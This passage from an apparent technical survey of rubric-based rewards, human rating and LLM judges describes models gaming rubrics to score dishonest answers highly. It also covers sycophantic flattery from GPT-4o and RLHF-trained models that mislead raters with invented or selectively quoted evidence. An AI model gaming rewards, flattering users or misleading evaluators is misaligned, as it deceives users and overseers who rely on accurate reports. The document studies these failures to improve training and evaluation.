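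The choice of criteria mattered more than their weights. In a further experiment with implicit aggregation, the score was 0.376 without weights and 0.372 with them. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 0.356, and replacing the tailored rubrics with a generic one lowered it to 0.290. Reference answers also helped. A policy trained on rubrics that o3-mini wrote with reference answers scored 35.9%, compared with 32.4% when o3-mini wrote the rubrics without them.

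### Separating good answers from excellent ones

A model that writes a rubric from the prompt alone tends to list things that any competent answer does. The criterion "The story includes a broken radio" can catch draft A, but it cannot separate C from D. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such rubrics on 350 response pairs from JudgeBench, a test of whether judges pick the better answer. GPT-4o chose correctly 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% with rubrics it had written from the prompts alone. When the rubric writer also saw sample responses, accuracy rose to 66.8%.

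Their method, recursive rubric decomposition (RRD), uses the samples to find criteria that are too broad:

1. A language model reads the prompt and eight sample responses, then proposes criteria.
2. If more than two of the eight responses meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones.
3. One filter discards criteria that favour a weak model's response over a strong model's. A second discards criteria that largely repeat others.
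4. The loop continues until the filters have rejected about 15 proposals.

For the lighthouse brief, the criterion "the broken radio matters to the story" might split into "the radio's failure causes a later event" and "the keeper's treatment of the dead radio reveals something the narrator leaves unsaid". The second criterion would favour D over C. On average, the loop expanded a rubric from about 7 criteria to about 20.

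The first filter relies on the strong model's response being better in every respect. If GPT-4o writes more ornate stories than the weaker Llama model, the filter could discard a good criterion about restraint.

RRD also adjusts the weights for overlap. "Vivid imagery" and "sensory detail" would both reward the ornate draft B, in effect counting one trait twice. Shen and colleagues derive a limit on the judge's error rate that falls as this ratio rises:

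(sum of weight × edge)² ÷ variance of the weighted errors

A criterion's edge is how much better it is than guessing. Suppose three criteria have the same edge μ and an error variance of 1, and two of them always err together. With equal weights, the ratio of the total score's squared edge to its error variance is 9μ² ÷ 5, or 1.8μ². RRD multiplies equal weights by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix, which records how the verdicts vary together. This reduces the weight of each overlapping criterion to about 0.71 and raises the ratio to 1.94μ², close to the maximum of 2μ². The adjustment needs no human labels because the overlaps can be measured from the judge's verdicts on unlabelled responses.

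GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench was 73.3% with these weights and 70.0% with the same criteria weighted equally. On a larger set of 10,200 human preferences, its accuracy was 73.7% with these weights, 71.2% with equal weights, and 67.1% with no rubric.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, explain why the best answers deserve most of the attention. In theory, training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model gives each output a new probability:

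new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score ÷ β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1. After training, 63% of outputs come from what was the top tenth of scores, and under 1% come from the bottom half. A scorer can therefore rank bad drafts carelessly at little cost, while a mistake among the best ones determines what the trained model writes.

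Their method scores a pool of responses with the current rubric, takes the two highest-scoring, and asks GPT-4.1 what distinguishes them. The answer becomes a new criterion or sharpens an old one, and the process repeats. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with rubrics made in several ways. Win rates are against a stronger version of the same model, and the last column shows the HealthBench score.

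| Responses used to refine the rubric | General win rate | Health win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One pair from a good model | 33.5% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One pair from an excellent model | 36.8% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four pairs from an excellent model | 38.7% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Four pairs from several excellent models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

Before training, the model's win rates were 5.2% and 10.8%, so even the unrefined rubrics helped a lot. Training it to imitate strong responses gave 35.9% and 25.8%, higher than with the unrefined rubrics, though on finance prompts the unrefined rubrics did better than imitation (37.2% against 26.0%). GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners, which may inflate the win rates. The HealthBench gains are better evidence because physicians wrote that benchmark's criteria.

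### Expert-written and generated rubrics

Mehta and colleagues argue for rubrics written by experts. Their ComplexConstraints training set has 1,000 prompts, each with 10 to 40 expert-written criteria. After training on about 900 of these prompts, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model met 73.4% of the criteria on unseen prompts, up from 57.9%. A Qwen model about 60 times larger met 73.9% without this training. The small model also gained 8 to 10 points on two outside tests of instruction following.

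Mehta and colleagues work at Surge AI, which sells human-written training data, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Scale AI, whose researchers worked on *Rubrics as Rewards* and *Chasing the Tail*, is in the same business. The result also comes from a single training run. No second model was trained on generated rubrics for the same prompts, so the experiment shows that expert rubrics work but not how much the experts added. Mehta and colleagues do cite a separate benchmark, RubricBench, which found human-written rubrics about 27 points more accurate than generated ones with the same judge.

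Generated rubrics can also repeat mistakes in the prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* includes a science prompt about how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The word appears to be a garbled form of "emulsifiers", yet the generated rubric gives 4 of its 25 points for explaining what immulcifiers do. A response could earn those points with an invented explanation and lose them for noting that the word looks wrong. An expert would probably have corrected the prompt.

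A reasonable way to divide the work is for experts to write reference answers and for a model to draft the rubrics, with experts checking a sample of them. Gunjal and colleagues saw better results with reference answers, which supports having experts write them.

### Criteria that stop teaching

A well-written criterion can still contribute nothing to training. Suppose all four lighthouse drafts meet the criterion with weight 5 and none meets the one with weight 2. Each criterion then adds the same amount to every draft's score, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group mean. The update depends only on the other two criteria, so half the judge's verdicts have no effect on it.

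Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, found that many important criteria were in one of these two states during training, and that the criteria that separated the rollouts were often not the ones people had weighted most heavily. Their method, POW3R, keeps the human weights for evaluation but adjusts the training weights as the policy changes, to favour the criteria that currently separate the rollouts.

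*RuACT* tests a simplified version based on the variance of each criterion's verdicts. If a share p of the drafts meet a criterion, the variance is p(1 − p). Suppose one draft in eight meets a criterion with weight 5, and four in eight meet a criterion with weight 3. Multiplying each weight by its variance gives 0.55 and 0.75, so the less important criterion now counts for more. Training first emphasizes the criteria the policy can learn soonest, and the more important criterion regains influence as more drafts meet it.

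However, a criterion on which the judge guesses at random also splits the group roughly in half, so it gets nearly the largest possible boost. It is therefore worth checking the wording of criteria before reweighting them.

Tyagi and colleagues report that, across three starting models and two datasets, POW3R beat ordinary rubric training in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same level in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. In an outside test, *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that its own method beat ordinary GRPO by 1.7 points and POW3R by 0.8, which puts POW3R about 0.9 points ahead of ordinary GRPO. POW3R's faster training may therefore matter more than its improvement to the final model.

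Reweighting cannot help when no rollout meets a criterion, because there is no successful draft to reinforce. Rajendhran and colleagues add a human-written story to each group, which can show the policy a quality that its own drafts lack. *CriPO* (2026) describes a related problem, that adding everything into one score hides what a draft did well. If the only draft in which the keeper makes a choice that requires a sacrifice is otherwise weak, its low total makes that choice less likely along with the rest of the draft.

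### Attacking a rubric before training

A policy in training will eventually produce bad drafts that satisfy the rubric, so it makes sense to look for such drafts first. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, built 169 tasks in which the supplied documents cannot support the requested answer. One task calls for a precise probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no prevention trials, so an honest answer has to explain that they support no such figure.

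Claude Sonnet's rubric for this task gave full marks on one criterion for an answer of 0.0%, on the grounds that no trial existed. A second model, told to score as highly as possible, answered 0.0% and got 100 out of 100, while the honest answer got 36.

Qin and colleagues count a rubric as exploited if a dishonest answer scores at least as high as an honest one. Across 150 tasks, the share of rubrics exploited ranged from 8% to 26% among the eleven models that wrote them. On 45 harder tasks, adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered this share from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. No rubric was exploited on those 45 tasks when it was written from the hidden record of what each answer could honestly claim, so sound rubrics are possible for these tasks.

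The exact rates are much less certain. Changing the model that decided whether an answer was dishonest moved the rate from 33% to 76%, even though the rubrics and answers stayed the same. Chance also affects whether a rubric is exploited. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 harder tasks, and on 27 of the tasks only some of the six were exploited. If one rubric is not exploited in a test, that is therefore weak evidence that the next rubric from the same model will be safe.

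*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such attacks to repair rubrics. An attacker model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. The usual judge confirms the full score, and a separate quality judge confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric, and the revision is kept only if the bad response now loses points and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The process runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after several rounds in a row without an accepted change. In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name, so the repair adds a check on the location.

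One could attack the lighthouse rubric with a bare summary: "The radio broke, so the keeper burned his late wife's chair, the one from the first line, to warn the ship." It meets all three wanted criteria and states no moral, but it isn't much of a story. A repair could require at least one scene that unfolds moment by moment.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs with known preferences. Their method averaged 77.1% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for the *Chasing the Tail* method, 72.1% for RRD with equal weights and 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt. Prompt-only rubrics thus don't always do as badly as they did in Shen and colleagues' test. The accuracy of Yang and colleagues' method fell to 71.7% when the model considered possible attacks without writing them out, and to 72.8% when it wrote responses without trying to exploit the rubric. Policies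 trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite filled every role except the usual judge, so defects it cannot recognise will remain after all seven rounds. This is a bigger problem for stories than for geography, because no document shows whether an ending is sentimental. Some defects will appear only once a policy has begun to exploit them, which is why other methods revise rubrics during training.

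### Literary qualities that resist division

Some qualities of a story, such as voice, pacing and irony, depend on how its parts fit together. Draft D depends on its refrain, but a criterion against repetition would penalise the refrain just as the code check did. A checklist can require a symbol or a surprising turn, but a policy can supply both without making the story better.

The rubric formula is weak here because it adds up criteria as if each had the same value in every draft. Suppose plain prose suits a quiet ending and ornate prose suits a grand one. If "plain prose" has weight a and "quiet ending" has weight b, the well-matched drafts score a + b and 0, and the mismatched drafts score a and b. Both pairs total a + b, so no choice of weights can rank both well-matched drafts above both mismatched ones.

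Defenders of rubrics can answer that this calls for a better criterion, such as "the prose suits the ending". The judge can apply that criterion, but this requires the kind of overall judgment that the rubric was supposed to break down. Defenders can also point to implicit aggregation, in which the judge weighs the criteria together. It beat the explicit sum in *Rubrics as Rewards*, but its score is harder to trace to individual criteria. Shen and colleagues argue that quality in open-ended tasks is spread across many small differences, which favours adding finer criteria over abandoning rubrics.

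A harder objection is that these rubrics can miss originality. RRD and *Chasing the Tail* find criteria by comparing existing responses, so a virtue that none of the samples has is unlikely to enter the rubric. If the keeper repairs the radio in every sampled story, the resulting criteria would give Draft D no credit for a keeper who still consults a dead radio every evening.

There is little direct evidence on fiction. Most of the training prompts in these experiments came from medicine, science, finance and general requests, and creative writing made up only 6% of the ComplexConstraints set. Rajendhran and colleagues still have the best result for rubric-like scoring of stories, but they had to add a penalty for purple prose. For stories, it seems safest to use a rubric for requirements and faults that a reader can name, and to compare whole texts when choosing between two accomplished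 drafts.

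## Collecting human judgments, and how they mislead

Every scorer that estimates quality depends on human judgments. A reward model learns from them, and developers check judges and rubrics against them. Mistakes in the judgments carry over into the scorer, so it matters who rates the outputs, what question they answer and how many people rate each one.

### Raters and questions

Users of a product supply the cheapest judgments, because a click on a thumbs-up button costs the developer almost nothing. But the clicks come only from users who choose to give feedback, and someone who asked a question because they didn't know the answer often can't tell whether the reply is right. Paid raters can follow instructions, pass a qualifying test and rate outputs that no user has requested, but they usually work quickly and have no use for the answer. Experts notice errors that others miss, but they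 are hard to recruit. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, a study of legal tutoring, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) invited all sixty professors who had recently taught contracts from a particular casebook, and sixteen took part.

Even non-expert judgments become expensive in large numbers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2024 experiment on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Wen, Zhong and colleagues paid raters $3 for each correct verdict on an answer about a long passage and $1.50 for each wrong one. At the higher rate, one verdict on each of 10,000 outputs would cost $30,000, and five verdicts on each would cost $150,000.

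Raters can give a number, choose between two outputs or edit the text. A number can show that all four lighthouse drafts are poor, but one rater's 4 may be another's 3. Asking for several numbers may also add less than it seems to. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025), experts rated stories for creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness. The four sets of ratings correlated at 0.83 to 0.89, so they gave largely the same information.

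A comparison avoids the problem of personal scales and fits the Bradley-Terry formula directly. It can't show that both outputs are bad, so Salinas and colleagues also let professors flag either answer as harmful to learning. They allowed no ties, so a professor who saw no difference still had to pick one. An edit takes the most time and gives the most information. If an editor cuts the moral from draft C, the cut shows the fault, the two versions form a comparison, and developers can train on the edited text.

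### Agreement and the limit on accuracy

Suppose 70% of readers prefer draft D to draft C. A scorer that always picks D matches a randomly chosen reader 70% of the time, and no scorer can do better on this pair. Two randomly chosen readers agree only 58% of the time, because both prefer D 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both prefer C 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). A scorer can therefore agree with readers more often than readers agree with each other.

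The same reasoning gives a range for a whole dataset. If two raters agree on a share a of the pairs, the best possible accuracy against one rater's choices lies between

a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) ÷ 2

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites 63% agreement between researchers and annotators for HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons between chatbot replies. If the two groups have similar views, the best possible accuracy on that dataset is between 63% and 75%. It is 75% if every pair divides the raters in the same proportion, and 63% if the raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. The fifty people Wu recruited matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

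An accuracy figure is hard to interpret unless we know how much the human raters agreed with each other, because their agreement limits the accuracy a judge can reach. Shen and colleagues reached 73.7% on human preferences with their reweighted rubrics, which could be close to that limit or well below it.

Extra raters raise the limit when the label is a majority vote. For the pair above, if readers err independently, a majority of three picks D 78% of the time and a majority of five picks it 84% of the time. If they are all biased toward ornate prose, a larger panel will only choose draft B more reliably. Agreement can therefore exceed accuracy. The verdicts of Wen and colleagues' programming raters correlated at 0.63 with one another but at 0.49 with whether the program worked.

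When 70% of raters prefer one response and 30% prefer the other, a majority vote hides the disagreement. Keeping the individual votes lets a reward model learn the 70% preference instead of treating it as unanimous. With a fixed budget, it usually makes sense to collect one vote per pair on many pairs for training, because random errors partly cancel across similar pairs. Test sets usually warrant several votes per pair, because each label is treated as the correct answer.

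### Experts and non-experts

Ismayilzada and colleagues asked 60 people and 60 language models to write stories of about five sentences around three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Two experts and three language models rated the 431 usable stories from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. Ninety-six non-experts rated 273 of them, with five ratings per story. All the judges also guessed whether a person or a model had written each story.

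| Judges | Creativity of human stories | Creativity of model stories | Author guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 94% |
| Non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 | 81% |
| Language models | 2.41 | 4.26 | 71% |

The experts rated stories higher when their content differed from that of other stories on the same three words. Non-experts and language models rated such stories lower, and favored stories that used more distinct words. The models' stories were longer, so a preference for length could explain part of the reversal.

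The "experts" were two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience, not professional authors or editors. They recognised machine-written stories almost every time, and a dislike of such stories could have lowered their ratings. But the non-experts usually recognised them too, and still rated them higher. The story-writing models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so the result is weak evidence of how experts would rate stories by current models.

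The three language models were the most consistent group, with reliability of 0.86 to 0.94 on the story ratings, compared with 0.62 to 0.90 for the experts and 0.43 to 0.71 for the non-experts. They also disagreed most with the experts. A developer who checked one of these judges only against the non-expert ratings would see that both favour the models' stories and might wrongly conclude that the judge is good.

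In the law study, expert judges favoured the models. The sixteen professors wrote short answers to questions of the kind that students bring to office hours. They then compared anonymous answers from colleagues with answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and from NotebookLM, a Google system that could consult the casebook. The models won about 75% of these contests, and all sixteen professors preferred the models' answers overall. Judges flagged 3.5% of the models' answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.1% of the professors' answers. (The study's total of 2,918 comparisons also includes some between the two models.)

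The instructions asked the professors to aim for three minutes or less per answer and to do no research. Longer answers won more often, but length and other measurable style features did not account for the whole gap. The sixteen volunteers came disproportionately from highly ranked law schools.

Salinas and colleagues conclude that the professors applied a shared professional standard. Pairs of judges agreed on about 77% of comparisons for policy questions and 65% for hypothetical cases. Two professors who each favoured the model's answer 74% of the time, roughly the rate for hypotheticals, would agree on 62% of comparisons even if they had nothing else in common. Salinas and colleagues calculated this baseline separately for each question, and actual agreement was generally well above it. However, the overall figures support a shared standard much more strongly for policy questions than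 for hypotheticals.

Experts may therefore be worth hiring as judges even for tasks where their own quick answers lose to a model's. Training methods that use human-written text as a reference or a high-scoring example assume that the text is better than the model's. A blind comparison with model outputs is an easy way to check this assumption before training starts.

### Approval in place of accuracy

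On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of good advice. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively attributes this behavior to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that, together, these changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

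For example, suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering reply 0.6, while users' clicks give the honest reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If clicks make up a fifth of the total weight, the honest reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up two fifths, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on the same kind of approval. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI's automated tests looked good, though none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user data, and later called this the wrong decision.

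*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports similar evidence from a controlled experiment with three versions of GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement, a strongly sycophantic version was told to do the opposite, and a baseline version had neither instruction. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the sycophantic version 8.7%. About 400 people then discussed policy questions with one of the versions or asked it for feedback on emails. They rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other two, and less trustworthy than the baseline. The quality of their final emails did not differ significantly between versions.

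Participants may have reacted to the objective version's tone more than to its accuracy, although it was instructed to remain respectful. They gave lower ratings for disagreement but did not rate the sycophantic version significantly above the baseline, so the experiment does not show that user ratings would make a model as sycophantic as that version.

The usual remedy is to give user approval less weight and to measure accuracy and sycophancy separately. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. These measures take time and expert labour, and if Naveed and Fain's result carries over to real products, they may also reduce user satisfaction somewhat. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* points out that no single default can suit 500 million weekly users. Letting users choose among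 personalities would help with differences in taste, but some might choose a flattering one.

### Wrong answers that persuade raters

Raters can misjudge accuracy even when they are trying to assess it. Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model makes this more likely. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. Its scores came from one of two reward models, built either from ratings of similar arguments or from general chatbot preferences. They also trained a model of the same size to write programs, with a reward that imitated a hurried rater by running only the two easiest tests. People then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

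| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate before | Raters' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After training, people approved the model's outputs more often, but correctness barely improved. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training with the task-specific reward, raters accepted 41.0% of its answers before training and 65.1% after. The trained model invented supporting evidence or quoted evidence selectively. The programs it wrote became harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that raters look for.

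Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the question task were not given the passage, so they could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. The policy received a version cut so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from it, so it could learn little except persuasion.

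Chandna and colleagues then reran the training with the general reward model. They supplied the full passages, used a newer policy model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, but it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the choice of model or the added reasoning also affected the result. They did not repeat the human ratings, the task-specific experiment or the programming training, though they found that roughly a third of the programming prompts were also cut short. The size of the original effect is now doubtful, but the basic risk remains plausible, as Chandna and colleagues themselves say.

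Newer evidence suggests that people accept wrong answers when nothing corrects them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer science, logic and probability questions, then discuss five of them with an assistant for up to five minutes each. In one condition, the assistant was instructed to argue for the wrong answer every time. Participants who learned the correct answer after each discussion came to rely on this assistant only 21% of the time. Without that feedback, it persuaded people 48% of the time, and an assistant that had always been right did no better (38%). Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. The experiment measures how vulnerable people are to assistants instructed to mislead them, not how often training produces misleading models.

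The remedy is to give raters the source material, more time, and regular items with known answers, and to show them the correct answer after each verdict. Raters then learn when to distrust a confident argument. Someone has to prepare the known answers, and the extra reading time means a budget covers fewer outputs. For open-ended work, the method works only for the parts that have a correct answer. Feedback can teach a rater to check the citations in a research plan, but not to judge whether the plan is worth carrying out, because there is no known answer to show.

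### A preference for familiar phrasing

Raters may also favour text because it reads like text they have seen before, which *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) calls typicality bias. Suppose two closing lines for the lighthouse story are equally good, but a language model assigns one of them ten times the probability of the other. If familiarity adds 0.3 times the natural logarithm of a line's probability to a rater's implicit score for it, the more probable line scores 0.69 higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters then choose it 67% of the time. A reward model trained on those choices will score the more probable line higher, and a policy trained on its scores will use lines like it more often, which is one cause of lost variety.

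Ratings collected by Ismayilzada and colleagues suggest a related bias. Non-experts gave lower creativity scores to stories with more novel combinations of words and to stories that differed more from the rest. The models' stories contained the phrase "in the heart of the" 33 times, while no five-word phrase occurred more than twice in the human stories. But familiar content is not the same as familiar phrasing. Each non-expert saw the stories one at a time, and a stock phrase can look good to someone who hasn't just read it in many other stories.

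Showing raters several outputs for the same prompt lets them see such repetition, but they have to read much more for each judgment. The other common solution is to hire experts. The experts in the story study rewarded difference, but such raters charge more, and relying on two people's taste can replace one bias with another. Developers could also estimate how much raters favour probable text and subtract that amount from the score. The correction would have to be small, because clear sentences are often probable and a large penalty would reward strangeness for its own sake.

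### Criteria that change during rating

A rater who has read two lighthouse stories may enjoy an ending in which the keeper learns patience. After forty stories with the same lesson, the rater may begin to mark it down. Shankar and colleagues described this effect in 2024 and called it criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out some of those criteria only by grading. The later judgments may well be better, but the early and late scores now measure different things. If the rater saw all the old model's stories first, the new model's stories will look worse than they are.

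Wu's more recent experiment suggests that raters' preferences can be loosely held. The fifty participants chose the better of two chatbot replies and then explained their choice. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the reply they had rejected as their choice. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One had chosen a reply that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, then praised the other reply as "specific and accurate" for calling Lucifer the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The missed swaps show that a fluent written reason is weak evidence of why a rater made a choice, which matters to anyone who turns raters' explanations into rubric criteria. Missing a swap does not prove that a rater would choose differently on another day.

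Wu also measured how unreliable labels affect a reward model by reversing some labels at random. With 10% reversed, accuracy on pairs fell by only 0.9 points, so a routine check would probably miss the damage. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies shrank faster, halving when 16% of labels were reversed for an 86-million-parameter model and 33% for a 2-billion-parameter one. Errors on close pairs did the most harm. Reversing the closest 30% of pairs changed the smaller model's preference on 40% of comparisons, while reversing the clearest 30% changed it on 23%. Raters are also likely to waver on close pairs, so extra votes are most useful there.

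The standard precaution against changing criteria is a trial round. Raters grade a varied sample, discuss their disagreements, settle the written criteria and grade the sample again. During the main round, developers mix old and new models' outputs in random order and repeat some earlier items to check whether each rater gives the same verdict. If 10% of items are repeats, a tenth of the labeling budget goes to items that already have labels. Whenever raters discover a criterion worth keeping, someone has to regrade the earlier outputs. Freezing the criteria from the start avoids this regrading, but the scorer then learns what the raters believed before they had read much of the model's work.

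## Testing a judge before optimising against it

Human labels have their faults, but a developer has little else to check a judge against before training begins.

### The test procedure

The basic test compares a judge's choices with people's choices on a set of output pairs. These pairs should be separate from any used to train the judge or adjust its prompt, since a prompt tuned on too few cases may fit only those cases. If a judge picks the preferred output in 75 of 100 pairs, its true rate of agreement with people could plausibly be from 66% to 82%. With 750 of 1,000, the range narrows to 72% to 78%.

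A developer can find out why a judge chose as it did by altering ordinary pairs in ways that should have a known effect. Agreement on the unaltered pairs does not show this.

| Change | Example with the lighthouse drafts | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order | Show C before D, then D before C | The same draft wins both times |
| Vary the length | Add 100 words of empty scenery to C | C's score does not rise |
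| Vary the style | Retell B's events in plain prose, then in ornate prose | The scores stay close |
| Add outputs by the judge's own model family | Mix them with other models' drafts that readers liked equally | They win about half the time |
| Add deliberately bad outputs | Shuffle D's sentences, or give it another story's ending | The damaged draft loses |

In the style test, the plain version of a story may really be better. A few readers should confirm that the two versions are equally good before anyone treats the judge's preference for one as a fault.

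Strong models rarely produce bad outputs, so testers have to create them on purpose. Li, Wu and colleagues found in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs* that both language models and crowdworkers struggled to identify poor texts, though the models did better overall. Testers also already know which faults they planted, so they don't need a rater to label them.

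Swapping the order gives more information than an average accuracy suggests. If the judge changes its choice when the order changes, it is right in exactly one of the two orders. Averaged over both orders, then,

accuracy = c × a + (1 − c) ÷ 2

where c is the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent and a is its accuracy on those pairs. An accuracy of 73% could come from a judge that is always consistent and right 73% of the time. It could also come from one that is consistent on 60% of pairs, right on 88% of those, and decided by position on the rest. The second judge is quite usable if the training code treats its inconsistent verdicts as ties.

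Repeating a judgment with the responses in the same order measures random variation in the judge's replies. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which trained models on creative writing, repeated each comparison seven times. The paper notes that this averages out the random variation but cannot settle comparisons that are inherently ambiguous.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which the judge and a human give the same verdict. It can be high by accident. If only 10% of drafts meet a criterion, a judge that never credits anyone agrees with the human labels 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

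kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their usual proportion of yes and no verdicts but assigned them at random. If observed agreement is 80% and chance agreement is 50%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. For the judge that never gives credit, observed and chance agreement are both 90%, so kappa is zero.

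*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which describes an open-source toolkit for rubric scoring, compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash as judges. Both marked the same reports by three research systems against 931 expert-written criteria. They agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.53. They disagreed on about 28% of verdicts for criteria about critical analysis, compared with 14% to 15% for criteria about listing items or depth of coverage.

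Gemini also gave higher scores than Sonnet, averaging 0.77 for OpenAI's research system against Sonnet's 0.62. A constant difference would not matter under GRPO, but with a fixed passing score, far more outputs would pass under Gemini than under Sonnet.

A third measure, Spearman's correlation, compares how the judge and the experts rank whole systems. It is 1 when the two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. *LitReview Arena* (2026) used it for programs that write literature reviews. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.4's correlations with experts on five aspects of quality ranged from 0.37 to 0.77. When the prompt included examples selected for the task and a calibration step, they ranged from 0.83 to 0.95. The same change raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's range from 0.61–0.81 to 0.82–0.98.

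These are large gains for little effort, but a ranking of systems averages over many outputs, so individual errors can cancel out. In a training group, the judge has to distinguish between several drafts that one policy wrote for the same prompt. Accuracy on pairs of these drafts is the more relevant measure, and it will usually be lower than accuracy at ranking systems.

### Wrong credits

A judge can get a rubric criterion wrong by failing to credit a draft that meets it or by crediting one that doesn't. Suppose 20 of 100 lighthouse drafts give the broken radio a real part in the plot. The judge credits 95% of those 20 and 10% of the other 80.

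| | Credited | Not credited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio matters to the plot | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Radio does not matter | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 27 | 73 | 100 |

Eight of the 27 credits (about 30%) are wrong. This is hard to see from the usual measures, since raw agreement is 91% and kappa is 0.75.

Suppose 20 of 100 drafts meet a criterion, and the judge wrongly credits 10% of the other 80. Making the judge better at recognising good drafts would hardly reduce the share of its credits that are wrong. Even if it credited all 20 good drafts, 8 of its 28 credits (29%) would be wrong. If it also halved its rate of false credit to 5%, that share would fall to 17%. If only 5 drafts in 100 meet the criterion, about two-thirds of the credits from a judge with the original 10% rate are wrong. Few drafts usually meet a criterion at the start of training, when the policy has yet to learn it.

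Missed credit and false credit also have different effects under GRPO. If only one draft in a group of eight meets the criterion and the judge misses it, the policy learns nothing about that criterion from the group. If none of the eight meets it, a judge with a 10% false-credit rate has a 57% chance of crediting at least one. If it credits exactly one, and this is the only criterion, that draft receives an advantage of 2.65, the same as a real success would. Missed credit can also do harm when other drafts in the group are correctly credited, but false credit can reward a fault even when no draft meets the criterion.

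A test should therefore report false credit separately for each criterion and include plenty of drafts that fail. An overall figure can hide a judge's weaknesses. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, and it classified the length of the reply correctly 81% of the time. It recognised 70% of the replies labelled too brief but only 14% of those labelled too long. A developer who trained against this judge would have almost no protection from padding. The judge's total scores were also 0.17 too high on a scale from 0 to 1.

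Examples in the prompt can reduce such errors, though not reliably. On chemistry exam answers, five graded examples raised Gemini's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%. Rao and Callison-Burch report that 54 wrong verdicts became right, but 32 right ones became wrong. A small language model that other researchers trained on the same grading task reached 86.8%.

### LitBench

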